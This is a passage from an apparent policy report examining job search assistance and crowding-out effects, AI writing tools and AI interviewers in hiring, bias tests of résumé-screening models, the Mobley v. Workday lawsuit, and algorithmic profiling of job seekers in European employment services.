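The share of graduates who were offered counseling made no detectable difference to the losses of the rest. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the experiment could hardly have detected a difference. Eligible graduates were only about 19 percent of young job seekers, so raising the share offered counseling from 25 to 75 percent changed the proportion of all young job seekers offered help by less than 10 percentage points. Fewer than half of those offered counseling accepted.

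Low take-up also explains why being offered counseling brought no gain on average. People who turned it down faced the same stiffer competition as people who were never offered it. Those who enrolled were about 3.6 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than they would have been without the program, though this estimate is imprecise. That is 36 more stable jobs per 1,000 participants, compared with 48 fewer among the 2,300 other eligible graduates in the same areas. In the model, crowding out can at most cancel the gain, so the true loss is probably smaller than 48. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the net loss too seriously, but they could not track losses among older or less educated job seekers, which would add to it.

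The gains also disappeared within 12 months, when graduates who had been offered counseling were no more likely to have a stable job than the others in their area. The program cost €585 more per participant than ordinary services. If it had not crowded out other job seekers, €100,000 would have paid for about ten stable jobs, each found roughly four months early, but the net gain was zero after subtracting the jobs those others missed out on.

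### More meetings in Sweden

The French graduates were an unusual group, and many of them were looking for work in a recession. Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2019), in *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, tested help for almost all newly unemployed people in 2015. They chose 72 public employment offices, most of which served a whole local labor market, and randomly selected 36 to offer extra meetings with a caseworker in the first three months of unemployment. At those offices, they used date of birth to assign about half of the new job seekers to the extra meetings.

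At offices without the program, about 39 percent of people left unemployment within three months. At offices with the program, job seekers assigned to extra meetings were 3.4 percentage points more likely to leave than those who were not assigned. About 1.5 points of this gap came from the job seekers who were not assigned doing worse than similar people at offices without the program. Averaged over both groups, the program raised exits from unemployment by only 0.25 points.

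The experiment alone does not give a precise estimate of the loss among people without extra meetings. Cheung and colleagues detected it by adding records going back to 2012, which let them account for lasting differences between offices. They measured whether people left unemployment, which usually but not always means finding a job.

Crowding out depended heavily on local unemployment. Where unemployment was above the median, people who got no extra help were 3.0 points less likely to leave unemployment in the first three months. Where it was below the median, they were 0.1 points less likely. Based on these figures, the program appears to have raised exits from unemployment by about 1.3 points in the stronger markets, counting both people who got extra help and people who didn't. It appears to have lowered them by about 0.7 points in the weaker markets, though the true effect there could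 easily be zero.

An office that gives more time to some job seekers might neglect others. This would look like crowding out, but a bigger budget could fix it. Cheung and colleagues found no sign of such neglect. People outside the program had as many meetings and referrals to vacancies as before, and saw caseworkers with similar experience and workloads. They seem to have lost out to participants in the competition for jobs.

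Caseworkers in the program referred people to 6.5 percent more vacancies, and job seekers applied for most of the extra ones. Job seekers sent no more applications in total, and there was no sign that caseworkers monitored their search more closely. Group meetings did not lead to more referrals and had smaller effects. Cheung and colleagues conclude that referrals explain the gain, but referrals may account for only part of it. For every 100 people, there were about ten extra applications to referred vacancies and more than three extra exits from unemployment. About a third of those applications would have had to succeed to explain all the exits, and applications rarely succeed that often, although the application count leaves out people who had already left unemployment.

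The caseworkers mostly gave people more referrals of the same kinds. Referrals rose by about 5 percent both inside and outside the occupation each person wanted. The program helped people reach suitable jobs sooner but didn't steer them toward different kinds of work, and crowding out is most likely when a program works this way.

Firms did seem to respond eventually. Vacancies in the program areas did not change in the spring, but in the fall they were about 7 percent higher than expected. This estimate is at best weakly significant. Pay in people's next jobs did not change.

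### Two Danish counties

The Danish program was more intensive. People took a two-week job search course after five or six weeks of unemployment, then met a caseworker every week or two. Those still unemployed after four months had to join a further program, such as training or a subsidized job. In *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, Gautier, Muller and colleagues (2018) studied people who became unemployed in two counties between November 2005 and February 2006. Those born in the first half of the month got the program.

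Earlier evaluations had compared participants with non-participants within the two counties and found large benefits. Gautier and colleagues also compared both groups with people in other counties, allowing for differences that existed a year earlier. After three months, participants were 5.9 percentage points more likely to have left unemployment than they would have been without the program, and non-participants were 3.3 points less likely. More than a third of the 9.2-point gap between the groups therefore came from non-participants' lower chances of leaving unemployment.

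This loss did not last. After a year, non-participants were 1.3 points more likely to have left unemployment than people elsewhere. Vacancies in the two counties also rose relative to the rest of Denmark, peaking at roughly 13 to 18 percent in May and June 2006, three or four months after the last participants joined, before falling back. This is consistent with firms responding with a delay, but the two counties had volunteered for the experiment, and something else could have affected hiring there.

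Neither the Swedish nor the Danish experiment shows what would happen if everyone got help, so both teams used models to estimate it. Cheung and colleagues estimated that a full program in Sweden would lower unemployment by about 0.2 percentage points. Gautier and colleagues estimated that one in Denmark would raise it by about half a point.

The models differ in how the help works. In the Danish model, participants find applying easier and send more applications. When everybody does so, several employers may choose the same person, and all but one of them have to restart their search. In the Swedish model, participants don't send more applications, but each one is more likely to succeed. Better-targeted applications may therefore still help at a scale where simply sending more does not. But both models' predictions at scale extrapolate well beyond the data. In their published version, Cheung,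 Egebark and colleagues (2025) say that the overall verdict depends on who is crowded out and on how many new vacancies firms create in response.

### Results that found little crowding out

Some studies found little or no sign of harm to other job seekers. In 2004, Richard Blundell and colleagues studied a British program for young unemployed people and found no significant difference between ineligible young people in areas with the program and those in areas without it. However, a related analysis that modeled the whole labor market found that counting indirect effects could turn a gain into a loss. The economist Amanda Pallais gave short jobs to workers on an online marketplace and found little sign that others lost work, but her experiment created jobs, which a counseling program does not.

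The recommender trials in Sweden and France found at most small congestion effects, and the German pilot with smaller caseloads found no harm at neighboring offices.

These results don't rule out harm to other job seekers, because the losses a small program causes can be spread too thinly to detect. Suppose a service helps 1,000 people, and its only effect is that 20 of them get jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone among 100,000 other job seekers. On average, the others' chance of finding a job falls by 0.02 percentage points. No trial could measure that, yet the program would have added nothing to total employment.

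### Moving people out of a shrinking occupation

When AI reduces hiring across an occupation, helping people find another job in that occupation will mostly change who gets the remaining openings. If there are 30 openings for 100 bookkeepers, a better résumé moves one bookkeeper ahead of another. Easier hiring might lead firms to create a few more openings, but a firm that has automated its accounts already has enough applicants.

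Total employment can rise if some bookkeepers move to an occupation that has unfilled vacancies. Suppose this occupation has 50 vacancies and 30 job seekers, and that anyone can do either job.

| Bookkeepers who switch | Total hires | Chance of a job for remaining bookkeepers | Chance of a job in the other occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| 20 | 80 | 37.5% | 100% |
| 50 | 80 | 60% | 62.5% |

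The first 20 moves add 20 hires and harm nobody. They also help the bookkeepers who stay, who then have fewer rivals. Any further moves only redistribute jobs, at the expense of people already looking in the other occupation.

The French and Swedish results support half of this argument, since crowding out was small where jobs were easier to find. But they compare places and periods, whereas the argument is about occupations within one place. The Dutch trial came closer to testing the argument, and found that advice to change occupation raised employment. However, its estimate of the loss to other job seekers came from a model.

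*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2022), by Steffen Altmann and colleagues, reports a Danish trial of similar advice, which helped only where few people received it. The trial gave job seekers an online page with suggested occupations and information about vacancies, and varied the share of people in each region who saw it. Altmann and colleagues attribute the result to competition among the recipients, who applied for similar vacancies. This matches the last row of the table.

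The table also assumes that anyone can do either job. The French trial of emails about hiring firms found that applications outside a person's own occupation succeed less often, so not every move would fill a vacancy. Some jobs stay open because they pay badly, require a license or are in the wrong town, and advice doesn't change that. No experiment has yet steered varying numbers of people from a shrinking occupation into one with unfilled vacancies and measured total employment. The case for steering people this way is plausible, and stronger than the case for helping them compete for the same jobs, but it relies on combining separate findings.

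The extent of crowding out in the United States now is hard to predict. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so the national labor market is stronger than the weak markets in the French and Swedish trials. But a laid-off developer competes mainly with other developers, and their job market may be much weaker than the national one.

Crowding out may still be acceptable if the people who gain need work more than those who lose. In Sweden, the program seemed to help immigrants, people with less education and people with long histories of unemployment more than others, while the losses were spread more evenly. Most of these differences could be due to chance. Help for people displaced by AI might instead shift jobs toward people who need them less. Services that select people from the benefit rolls would favor experienced workers, who could take some jobs that would otherwise have gone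 to new graduates, and few such programs reach new graduates.

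## What happens when applicants and employers both use AI?

AI writing tools can help a job seeker get hired, and AI interviewers can help an employer find more people worth hiring. The results look worse when everyone uses such tools. On one freelance platform, applications per job more than doubled after ChatGPT appeared, and a tailored application lost much of its value. Employers gave more weight to a freelancer's record on the platform, which newcomers don't have. Most of the evidence comes from freelance platforms and call centers, so it is only a rough guide to what laid-off workers in other fields, such as accountants, will face.

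### Correcting a résumé

The largest experiment on writing help took place on an online labor market in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) report giving a writing tool to a random half of 480,948 people signing up as freelancers. The tool underlined mistakes in their profiles, which serve as résumés, and suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style. The results cover the 194,700 people who finished a profile that the platform approved.

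People with the tool were 8 percent more likely to get hired in the following weeks, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 percent. They didn't send more applications or ask for higher pay, so the gain came from how employers responded to their profiles.

Good writing might help applicants because it makes their skills easier to see, which van Inwegen and colleagues call the clarity view, or because employers take it as evidence of ability, the signaling view. Under the signaling view, the tool would have misled employers, and they should have been disappointed with the people they hired. But they were about as satisfied with freelancers who had the tool as with the rest, giving them average ratings of 8.84 and 8.835 out of 10.

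This supports the clarity view, but the test may not be very sensitive. The extra hires made up only about 7 percent of all hires in the group with the tool, so if employers had rated them a whole point lower, the group's average would have fallen by less than 0.1, which is within the margin of error. Van Inwegen and colleagues calculate that their test was more sensitive than this estimate implies. The study also could not measure crowding out.

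### Letters as signals

A letter can also be useful to an employer because it takes effort to write. Suppose half the applicants for a job are capable. They understand the work, so they can write a letter tailored to the job in 20 minutes, while weak applicants need two hours. If each applicant is willing to spend up to an hour to improve their chances, only the capable ones will write a letter. An employer who picks at random from the letter writers will then always hire a capable person, even if the job involves no writing. Economists call such a letter a signal, following a theory Michael Spence published in 1973. Once a chatbot can write the letter in seconds, everyone sends one, and picking at random gets the employer a capable person only half the time.

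Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a large freelance platform. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fit the job, and the platform's click records to estimate how long the freelancer had spent on the proposal.

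Before ChatGPT, the proposals worked as signals. Freelancers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one, and those who made more effort were more likely to complete the job well. The table shows how this changed. A "better" proposal or record scores one standard deviation higher on the relevant measure.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
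| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a better record on the platform | $28 | $46 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications per job that the client probably considered | 12 | 17 |

The later figures in the first four rows start in late March 2024. By then, freelancers were spending less time on their proposals, the proposals fit the job more closely, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

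To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and removed signaling from it. In the model, clients hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, and average pay falls by 5 percent. These simulations assume that proposals carry no information. Clients in the real data still valued tailored proposals more than half as much as before, so the true effect by 2024 was probably smaller.

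The two studies can be reconciled. The résumé tool made people's existing skills and experience clearer, and that information is still useful if everyone presents it well. Tailored proposals were valuable because some people would not make the effort to write one, so they lost value once writing one no longer took effort. The résumé tool also corrected text that people had written themselves, and only new users had it, whereas anyone on Freelancer.com could use ChatGPT.

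An employment service would probably do more lasting good by helping people write one clear résumé than by helping them produce hundreds of tailored letters. Some evidence conflicts with this. Before ChatGPT, clients on Freelancer.com paid more for tailored applications but not measurably more for general qualities such as clean grammar, which the résumé tool improved.

### Interviews by AI

Employers have begun to use AI to collect information about applicants as well as to read it. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview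 guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start of each call that it was an AI. Afterward, applicants took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter decided whom to hire.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human, a 12 percent increase. They were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to still be in it after a month. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), a later version, reports in its abstract that the productivity of the people hired did not fall. Most of the company's recruiters had not expected such results, and 48 percent of those surveyed had predicted lower retention.

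The AI covered the required topics slightly more consistently, and recruiters gave its interviews fewer low scores and more medium ones. The share of high scores hardly changed, so the gains went to applicants near the borderline. But part of the effect may have nothing to do with AI, because recruiters scored their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, and they may judge their own more harshly. A fair test would also have had recruiters score interviews that a colleague had conducted.

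Better interviews could produce more hires at this company because it had a steady supply of vacancies and hired everyone it considered good enough. An employer with one opening will still hire one person, however good its interviews are.

Applicants seemed content with AI interviews. When the company offered a choice, 78 percent picked the AI. In a survey, 3.3 percent of people interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent of those interviewed by a human, though only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey. The AI had technical problems in 7 percent of interviews, and another 5 percent of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to it.

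Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had somewhat lower test scores, so an employer could treat that choice as a bad sign. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes a model based on the same experiment. In the model, weaker applicants do worse when employers take the choice into account than when employers assign interviewers at random.

Since the experiment, Jabarian has taken an unpaid advisory post at the partner company, which had no role in the analysis.

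### How software screens résumés

Many employers use software to rank applications before anyone reads them. Workday, which sells personnel software to large companies, offers a tool that extracts skills from a job ad and an application, then rates how well they match. According to a 2025 court order in *Mobley v. Workday Inc*, the employer sees a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

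Nobody knows exactly how many employers rely on such tools. Surveys show that more than 80 percent of American employers use AI in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), but that can include drafting job ads. A group of rejected applicants had applied to roughly 600 employers, and Workday told a court that only 112 of those employers had switched on one of the AI features at issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday has a legal interest in a low number, and the other employers may have used different software. Even so, many rejections that applicants blame on AI may have had another cause.

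### Tests for bias

Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model the same résumé under different names. The results depend heavily on the model and the instructions.

In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job ad. The models favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests and names associated with women in 11 percent. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues reported that chatbots scoring about 361,000 invented résumés gave women higher scores than similar men, but gave Black men lower ones. They estimated that the gaps could change a person's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

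Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested newer models the same year, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found little bias with simple prompts, but when they added realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to be selective, the models favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably fix this. Employers now have newer models, which may behave differently again, so a test of one system is weak evidence about another.

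Age has received less attention. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues reported in 2025 that ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced when it wrote résumés for them, and gave its highest ratings to older men.

In a 2025 study, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that language models favored résumés they had written over equally good ones by people. In their simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist. This gives job seekers a reason to use AI even if it doesn't impress human readers, and it puts people who don't know which model to use at a disadvantage.

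All these tests used artificial selection decisions. Human recruiters are not neutral either. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers and reported in 2022 that applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back. AI scores can reduce such gaps. In an experiment on recruitment for a technology job, Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci found that evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when evaluators saw each applicant's AI score.

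### More applications, but not faster hiring

After ChatGPT's release, an application on Freelancer.com was 45 percent as likely to succeed as before, so a freelancer had to send more than twice as many for the same chance of work. Clients still filled almost as many of their jobs.

AI was probably not the only cause of the extra applications. The number of freelancers who applied for the coding jobs rose by 46 percent between the two periods, while the average number of applications per freelancer rose by 23 percent, so newcomers account for more of the increase than mass applying does. Some newcomers may have joined because AI let them write proposals or code, others because they had lost work elsewhere.

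Figures for salaried jobs are less informative. LinkedIn told the *New York Times* in 2025 that applications on its site had risen more than 45 percent in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. A weak job market would also increase applications, and the figure doesn't show how many came from AI tools. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) reports testimony that employers using Workday's software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about 13 applications per offer, but there is no comparable figure from before ChatGPT.

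Employers' use of AI may add to the congestion. Emma Wiles and John Horton ran an experiment in which employers on an online labor market received an AI-written first draft of their job ad. These employers posted more jobs but did not hire more people, so job seekers spent time applying for jobs that were never filled.

AI interviews did not shorten hiring in the Philippine experiment. The AI reached applicants a median of 0.3 days after they applied, compared with 0.5 for human recruiters. But recruiters then took 6.7 days to make an offer, compared with 2.6 days when they had conducted the interview themselves. Among people who started work, the whole process took a median of 22 days with AI and 19 without it, a difference only weakly significant. LinkedIn says its AI hiring agent saves recruiters more than four hours per job, but this is a vendor's estimate of recruiters' time, not evidence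 that anyone gets a job sooner.

### Fraud and track records

Evidence on fake applicants comes from court cases, surveys and forecasts. In 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to more than eight years in prison for helping North Korean workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The same year, the consultancy Gartner reported that 6 percent of the 3,000 job candidates it surveyed admitted to impersonating someone in an interview or having someone impersonate them. Gartner's widely repeated prediction that a quarter of candidate profiles will be fake by 2028 is a guess, and the company sells advice on the problem.

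Employers who can't trust an application may rely more on what is harder to fake, such as referrals, degrees and past employers. Good data on whether salaried employers are doing this are scarce. The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where a good record became more valuable. The platform ranks applicants mainly by reputation and past performance, and clients considered a smaller share of the list as it grew longer. A newcomer's good proposal was therefore more likely to go unread.

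Relying on records may also produce worse choices. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics clients can see, including reputation, explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal. The shift toward records may not be general. Siddiq and Zhang find that track records on Upwork lost some of their value and price mattered more. Their data cover more kinds of work and run to 2026, so price may have begun to replace both reputation and writing.

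### What this means for someone changing occupation

Suppose the bookkeeper now applies for a job handling insurance claims. Few past hires in that job were bookkeepers, so a system that learns from past hires will probably give her a low score. If nobody interviews her, the employer never finds out whether the score was wrong. She could once have made up for her lack of claims experience with a letter explaining why her skills suited the job, but that letter now looks like everyone else's. Former colleagues could refer her, but most of them work in bookkeeping and probably have few contacts in insurance.

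Exploratory algorithms are designed for this problem. Suppose an employer found that 20 percent of the 400 experienced claims handlers it interviewed were good enough to hire, as was one of the ten bookkeepers. Because the employer has interviewed so few bookkeepers, their true success rate could plausibly be as high as 40 percent, while the rate for claims handlers is unlikely to exceed 24 percent. An ordinary algorithm ranks people by the best estimate, so it always picks claims handlers. An exploratory one ranks them by the top of the plausible range, so it selects some bookkeepers for interview and revises its estimate as results come in.

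Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this approach on past applications for professional jobs at a large American company. The people their algorithm selected were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters had picked, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. An ordinary algorithm also improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The study did not cover career changers, but the same logic should apply to any group with few past hires. A company with hundreds of experienced applicants may see little reason to pay for the extra interviews.

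Even an ordinary algorithm can help if past recruiters were inconsistent, because it can learn from any unusual candidates who got through and did well. In a field experiment on hiring for office jobs, Bo Cowgill found that candidates chosen by machine learning were 14 percent more likely to pass interviews and receive an offer than those chosen by people. The gains came mainly from applicants without referrals, relevant experience or the usual credentials.

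Skills tests let applicants show directly what they can do. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that after 15 firms introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, new hires stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers who often overruled the test hired people who left sooner. In South Africa, Eliana Carranza and colleagues tested young job seekers and gave some a certificate of their results to show employers. Employment in that group rose by about 5 percentage points. An employment service could issue such certificates, though a 45-year-old with a long career in another field may gain less from one than a young person with no career.

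AI makes some tests cheaper to run. *Better Together* (2025) describes experiments in which applicants complete a structured AI interview and recruiters receive a report on their skills. In an earlier version, the AI interview raised the share of selected candidates who passed the final human interview by about 20 percentage points, and the benefit was larger for people with less experience or no advanced degree. But only about a quarter of those invited completed the interview, which takes 30 to 40 minutes. Completing it may itself signal interest in the job, much as a tailored letter used to, but someone who has to take one for each of 30 applications would spend 15 to 20 hours on them.

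Human review may also make rejection easier to accept. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an employer when a manager reviewed the AI's decision to reject them. Neither result shows that the manager's review helped more of them get hired.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main American legal challenge to AI screening began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and that all of them turned him down, sometimes within hours.

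The case could affect career changers because many employers use the same vendor. If ten employers assess an unusual candidate separately and she has a 10 percent chance of an offer from each, she has a 65 percent chance of at least one offer. If all ten rely on the same score, her chance could be close to 10 percent. Workday replies that each customer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject.

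Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let Mobley argue disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intention. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, supported him at that stage. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits have therefore become more important for challenging practices that have a disparate impact.

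In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can cover Workday's screening of people in other states. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people by using indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Displaced workers often have such gaps too, but the law would not protect them for that alone. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim.

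The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the group of older applicants. It argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age and gave no opinion on whether the software caused any rejections. No court has ruled on whether the software discriminates. Judge Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

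## Can algorithms decide which job seekers need help?

Algorithms can predict roughly who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time, but that is different from predicting who will benefit from help. In Belgium, counseling sped up job finding on average but did little for the people at greatest risk. Swiss caseworkers who saw risk predictions gave extra time to job seekers with good prospects, the opposite of what their managers intended. People displaced by AI pose a further problem because a steady career lowers the risk that the models predict.

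Employment services want these tools because they have too few caseworkers. The Brussels Times' *Rise in digital tools reshapes jobseeker services as EU labour markets evolve* (2026) reports that 62 percent of European services cut staff between 2023 and 2025, and 63 percent use AI to profile job seekers or match them to vacancies.

### From records to a risk score

Profiling means using data to predict a job seeker's outcome, usually long-term unemployment, which most European countries define as more than a year out of work. *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021) distinguishes profiling from targeting, which selects a program for each person, and from matching people to vacancies. Some services leave profiling to the caseworker's judgment or use fixed rules, such as giving priority to everyone over 50. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*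 (2021) contrasts both with statistical profiling, in which a model estimates each person's risk from the records of earlier job seekers.

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes a statistical system that the Swiss canton of Fribourg tried in 2013. Caseworkers met new job seekers within two or three weeks and recorded their motivation, self-confidence, salary expectations and the quality of their applications. Software combined these notes with official records, about 250 variables in all, and predicted how many days each person would take to find a job. The caseworker saw the result on a "barometer" that sorted people into risk categories.

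The predictions were off by 58 to 93 days on average, depending on the person's age, sex and language region. The typical prediction was about 155 days, so the system could separate groups with good and bad prospects but was much less reliable for any one person. Caseworkers guessed about 140 days on average and often underestimated the risk of a long spell.

In *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment*, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2023) used Swedish records to add more information about job seekers to a model based only on standard facts such as age and education. This more than doubled the model's predictive power, and most of the gain came from people's employment history.

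The number of people an employment office can help depends on its counseling capacity as well as the accuracy of its predictions. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses German records in which about 15 percent of unemployment spells last more than a year. If 150 of 1,000 new job seekers will become long-term unemployed and an office can counsel 100 people, even perfect predictions would leave out 50 of the 150. If only 40 percent of the people flagged would become long-term unemployed, the office would reach 40 of them. Raising that share to 50 percent would reach ten more, while doubling the number of places would reach 30 more, even if the share fell to 35 percent. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) also treats German profiling as a choice about capacity as well as prediction.

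### Why high risk doesn't mean high benefit

Suppose an office can counsel two of these five people. The percentages are invented.

| Job seeker | Chance of work within a year without counseling | With counseling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker with a back injury | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Parent returning after ten years | 35% | 38% | 3 points |
| Laid-off bookkeeper | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
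| New graduate | 65% | 74% | 9 points |
| Software developer with job offers pending | 90% | 91% | 1 point |

Targeting by risk selects the warehouse worker and the parent, while targeting by response selects the bookkeeper and the graduate. If 100 offices faced the same choice, targeting by risk would put about five more people into work and targeting by response about 21, ignoring crowding out. An office may reasonably care more about a job for the warehouse worker, who would otherwise probably be out of work for a long time. But it would have to value that job at least 4.5 times as highly as the graduate's (9 / 2) to justify counseling the warehouse worker instead.

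Sebastian Ernst, Andreas Mueller and Johannes Spinnewijn addressed this trade-off in *At Risk or Responsive*, an October 2026 column based on their research in Belgium. According to STICERD's *VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors* (2026), they found that job search counseling got people into work faster but had little effect on those at greatest risk of long-term unemployment. Choosing people by both predicted risk and predicted response could make the same amount of support substantially more effective. The economists conclude that those at greatest risk need a different kind of support, not that services should give up on them. That seems right, since interview practice can't do much for somebody whose main obstacle is poor health or a lack of childcare.

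A job seeker's response to a program is harder to predict than their risk of long unemployment. An employment service eventually learns how long each person was unemployed, but to measure response it needs a comparison group, preferably chosen by lottery, and an estimate of how the program's effect varies across kinds of people. A sample large enough to measure the average effect well is often too small to measure that variation. A response estimate also applies only to the program and labor market it came from.

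Many services use a job seeker's predicted risk of long-term unemployment to decide who gets help, without estimating how much a program would help that person. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024) argues that nobody has properly justified using risk predictions in place of program effects. In its Swiss case study, assigning programs by their estimated effect on each person could reduce both long-term unemployment and the gap in reemployment between women and men.

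The people who respond least to one program may respond well to another, so the Belgian result on counseling does not mean that help is generally wasted on people with poor prospects. *Priority to Unemployed Immigrants* examined training in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. In its simulations, giving priority to people with low employability, mostly recent migrants, achieved about half the gain of a far more sophisticated method of assigning people. Nevada's compulsory interviews also helped people with low employment rates most.

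A risk score can also be useful to the job seeker. Denmark's profiling tool used age cutoffs, so people just above and below a cutoff were nearly identical, but only some of them were told they were at high risk. *Job Search, Overoptimism and Statistical Profiling* (Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen, 2024) found that those who got the warning were more likely to leave unemployment, though their reasons for leaving differed and some may have left without finding a job.

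### What caseworkers do with a score

In Fribourg, software predicted how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, but showed the prediction to the caseworker in only a random half of cases. Arni and Körtner compared the two halves, which together covered 3,183 people served by 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. The canton wanted caseworkers to concentrate on people at risk of long-term unemployment. When caseworkers saw a prediction, they adjusted their expectations to it, but they became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month with people predicted to have short spells of unemployment. Those people lowered the pay they would accept and left unemployment faster, with no change in their later wages.

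Arni and Körtner's explanation is that a prediction makes a caseworker easier to blame. If a job seeker stays unemployed for a year, the caseworker can usually say that the case was difficult, but that excuse is weaker if the software predicted three months. The effect was largest where the caseworker also expected a short spell, which fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test the motive directly. A service might get a different result if it hid the predictions from supervisors or judged caseworkers by their work with high-risk clients.

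Caseworkers can also know more than the software. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that the algorithm in Flanders assigned only a small fraction of people to counseling. Counselors seemed to have information about people's prospects that the score lacked. That is a reason to let caseworkers overrule the score, but they don't always do so. When Poland profiled unemployed people by computer, staff changed fewer than one in 100 of the results.

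### Disputes over who gets help

In 2018, Austria's public employment service announced an algorithm to sort newly unemployed people by their job prospects. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) describes three groups: people with good prospects over the next six months, people with bad prospects over the next two years, and a middle group of everyone else. The middle group would get most of the expensive programs, such as training, while people with bad prospects would mostly get cheaper support from outside counselors. The service argued that expensive programs seldom got people with bad prospects into work, and said that caseworkers would make the final decision.

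Critics pointed out that a published version of the model lowered a person's score for being a woman, for being over 50 and, among women only, for having caring responsibilities. The service replied that the model described disadvantages that already existed in the labor market, and that it had separate targets for spending on women. Both claims can be true, and whether a low score harms someone depends on what the service does with it. The model would favor women if low scores brought more help, but in Austria low scores could have brought less.

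The service's argument about costly programs concerned how much people would benefit from them, but it grouped people by their job prospects. A person with poor prospects might still gain a lot from training, as the Flemish simulations suggest.

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in 2020, and a court lifted the ban a few months later. In December 2023 the highest administrative court overturned that decision and sent the case back, asking how far the score would determine caseworkers' decisions in practice. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and a decision signed by a caseworker can still count as one if the caseworker always follows the score. The service had still not put the system into regular use.

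Caseworkers at Sweden's employment service already consult its profiling tool when deciding whether to refer somebody to Rusta och matcha ("equip and match"), a program for people who need extra support in their search. According to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), the tool uses country of birth, disability, sex, age and education, among other data. The agency argues that without the tool, caseworkers would assess similar people differently. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that job seekers don't learn that the tool has profiled them, that it is inaccurate, that caseworkers don't know how it works and that lawyers at the agency had resigned in protest.

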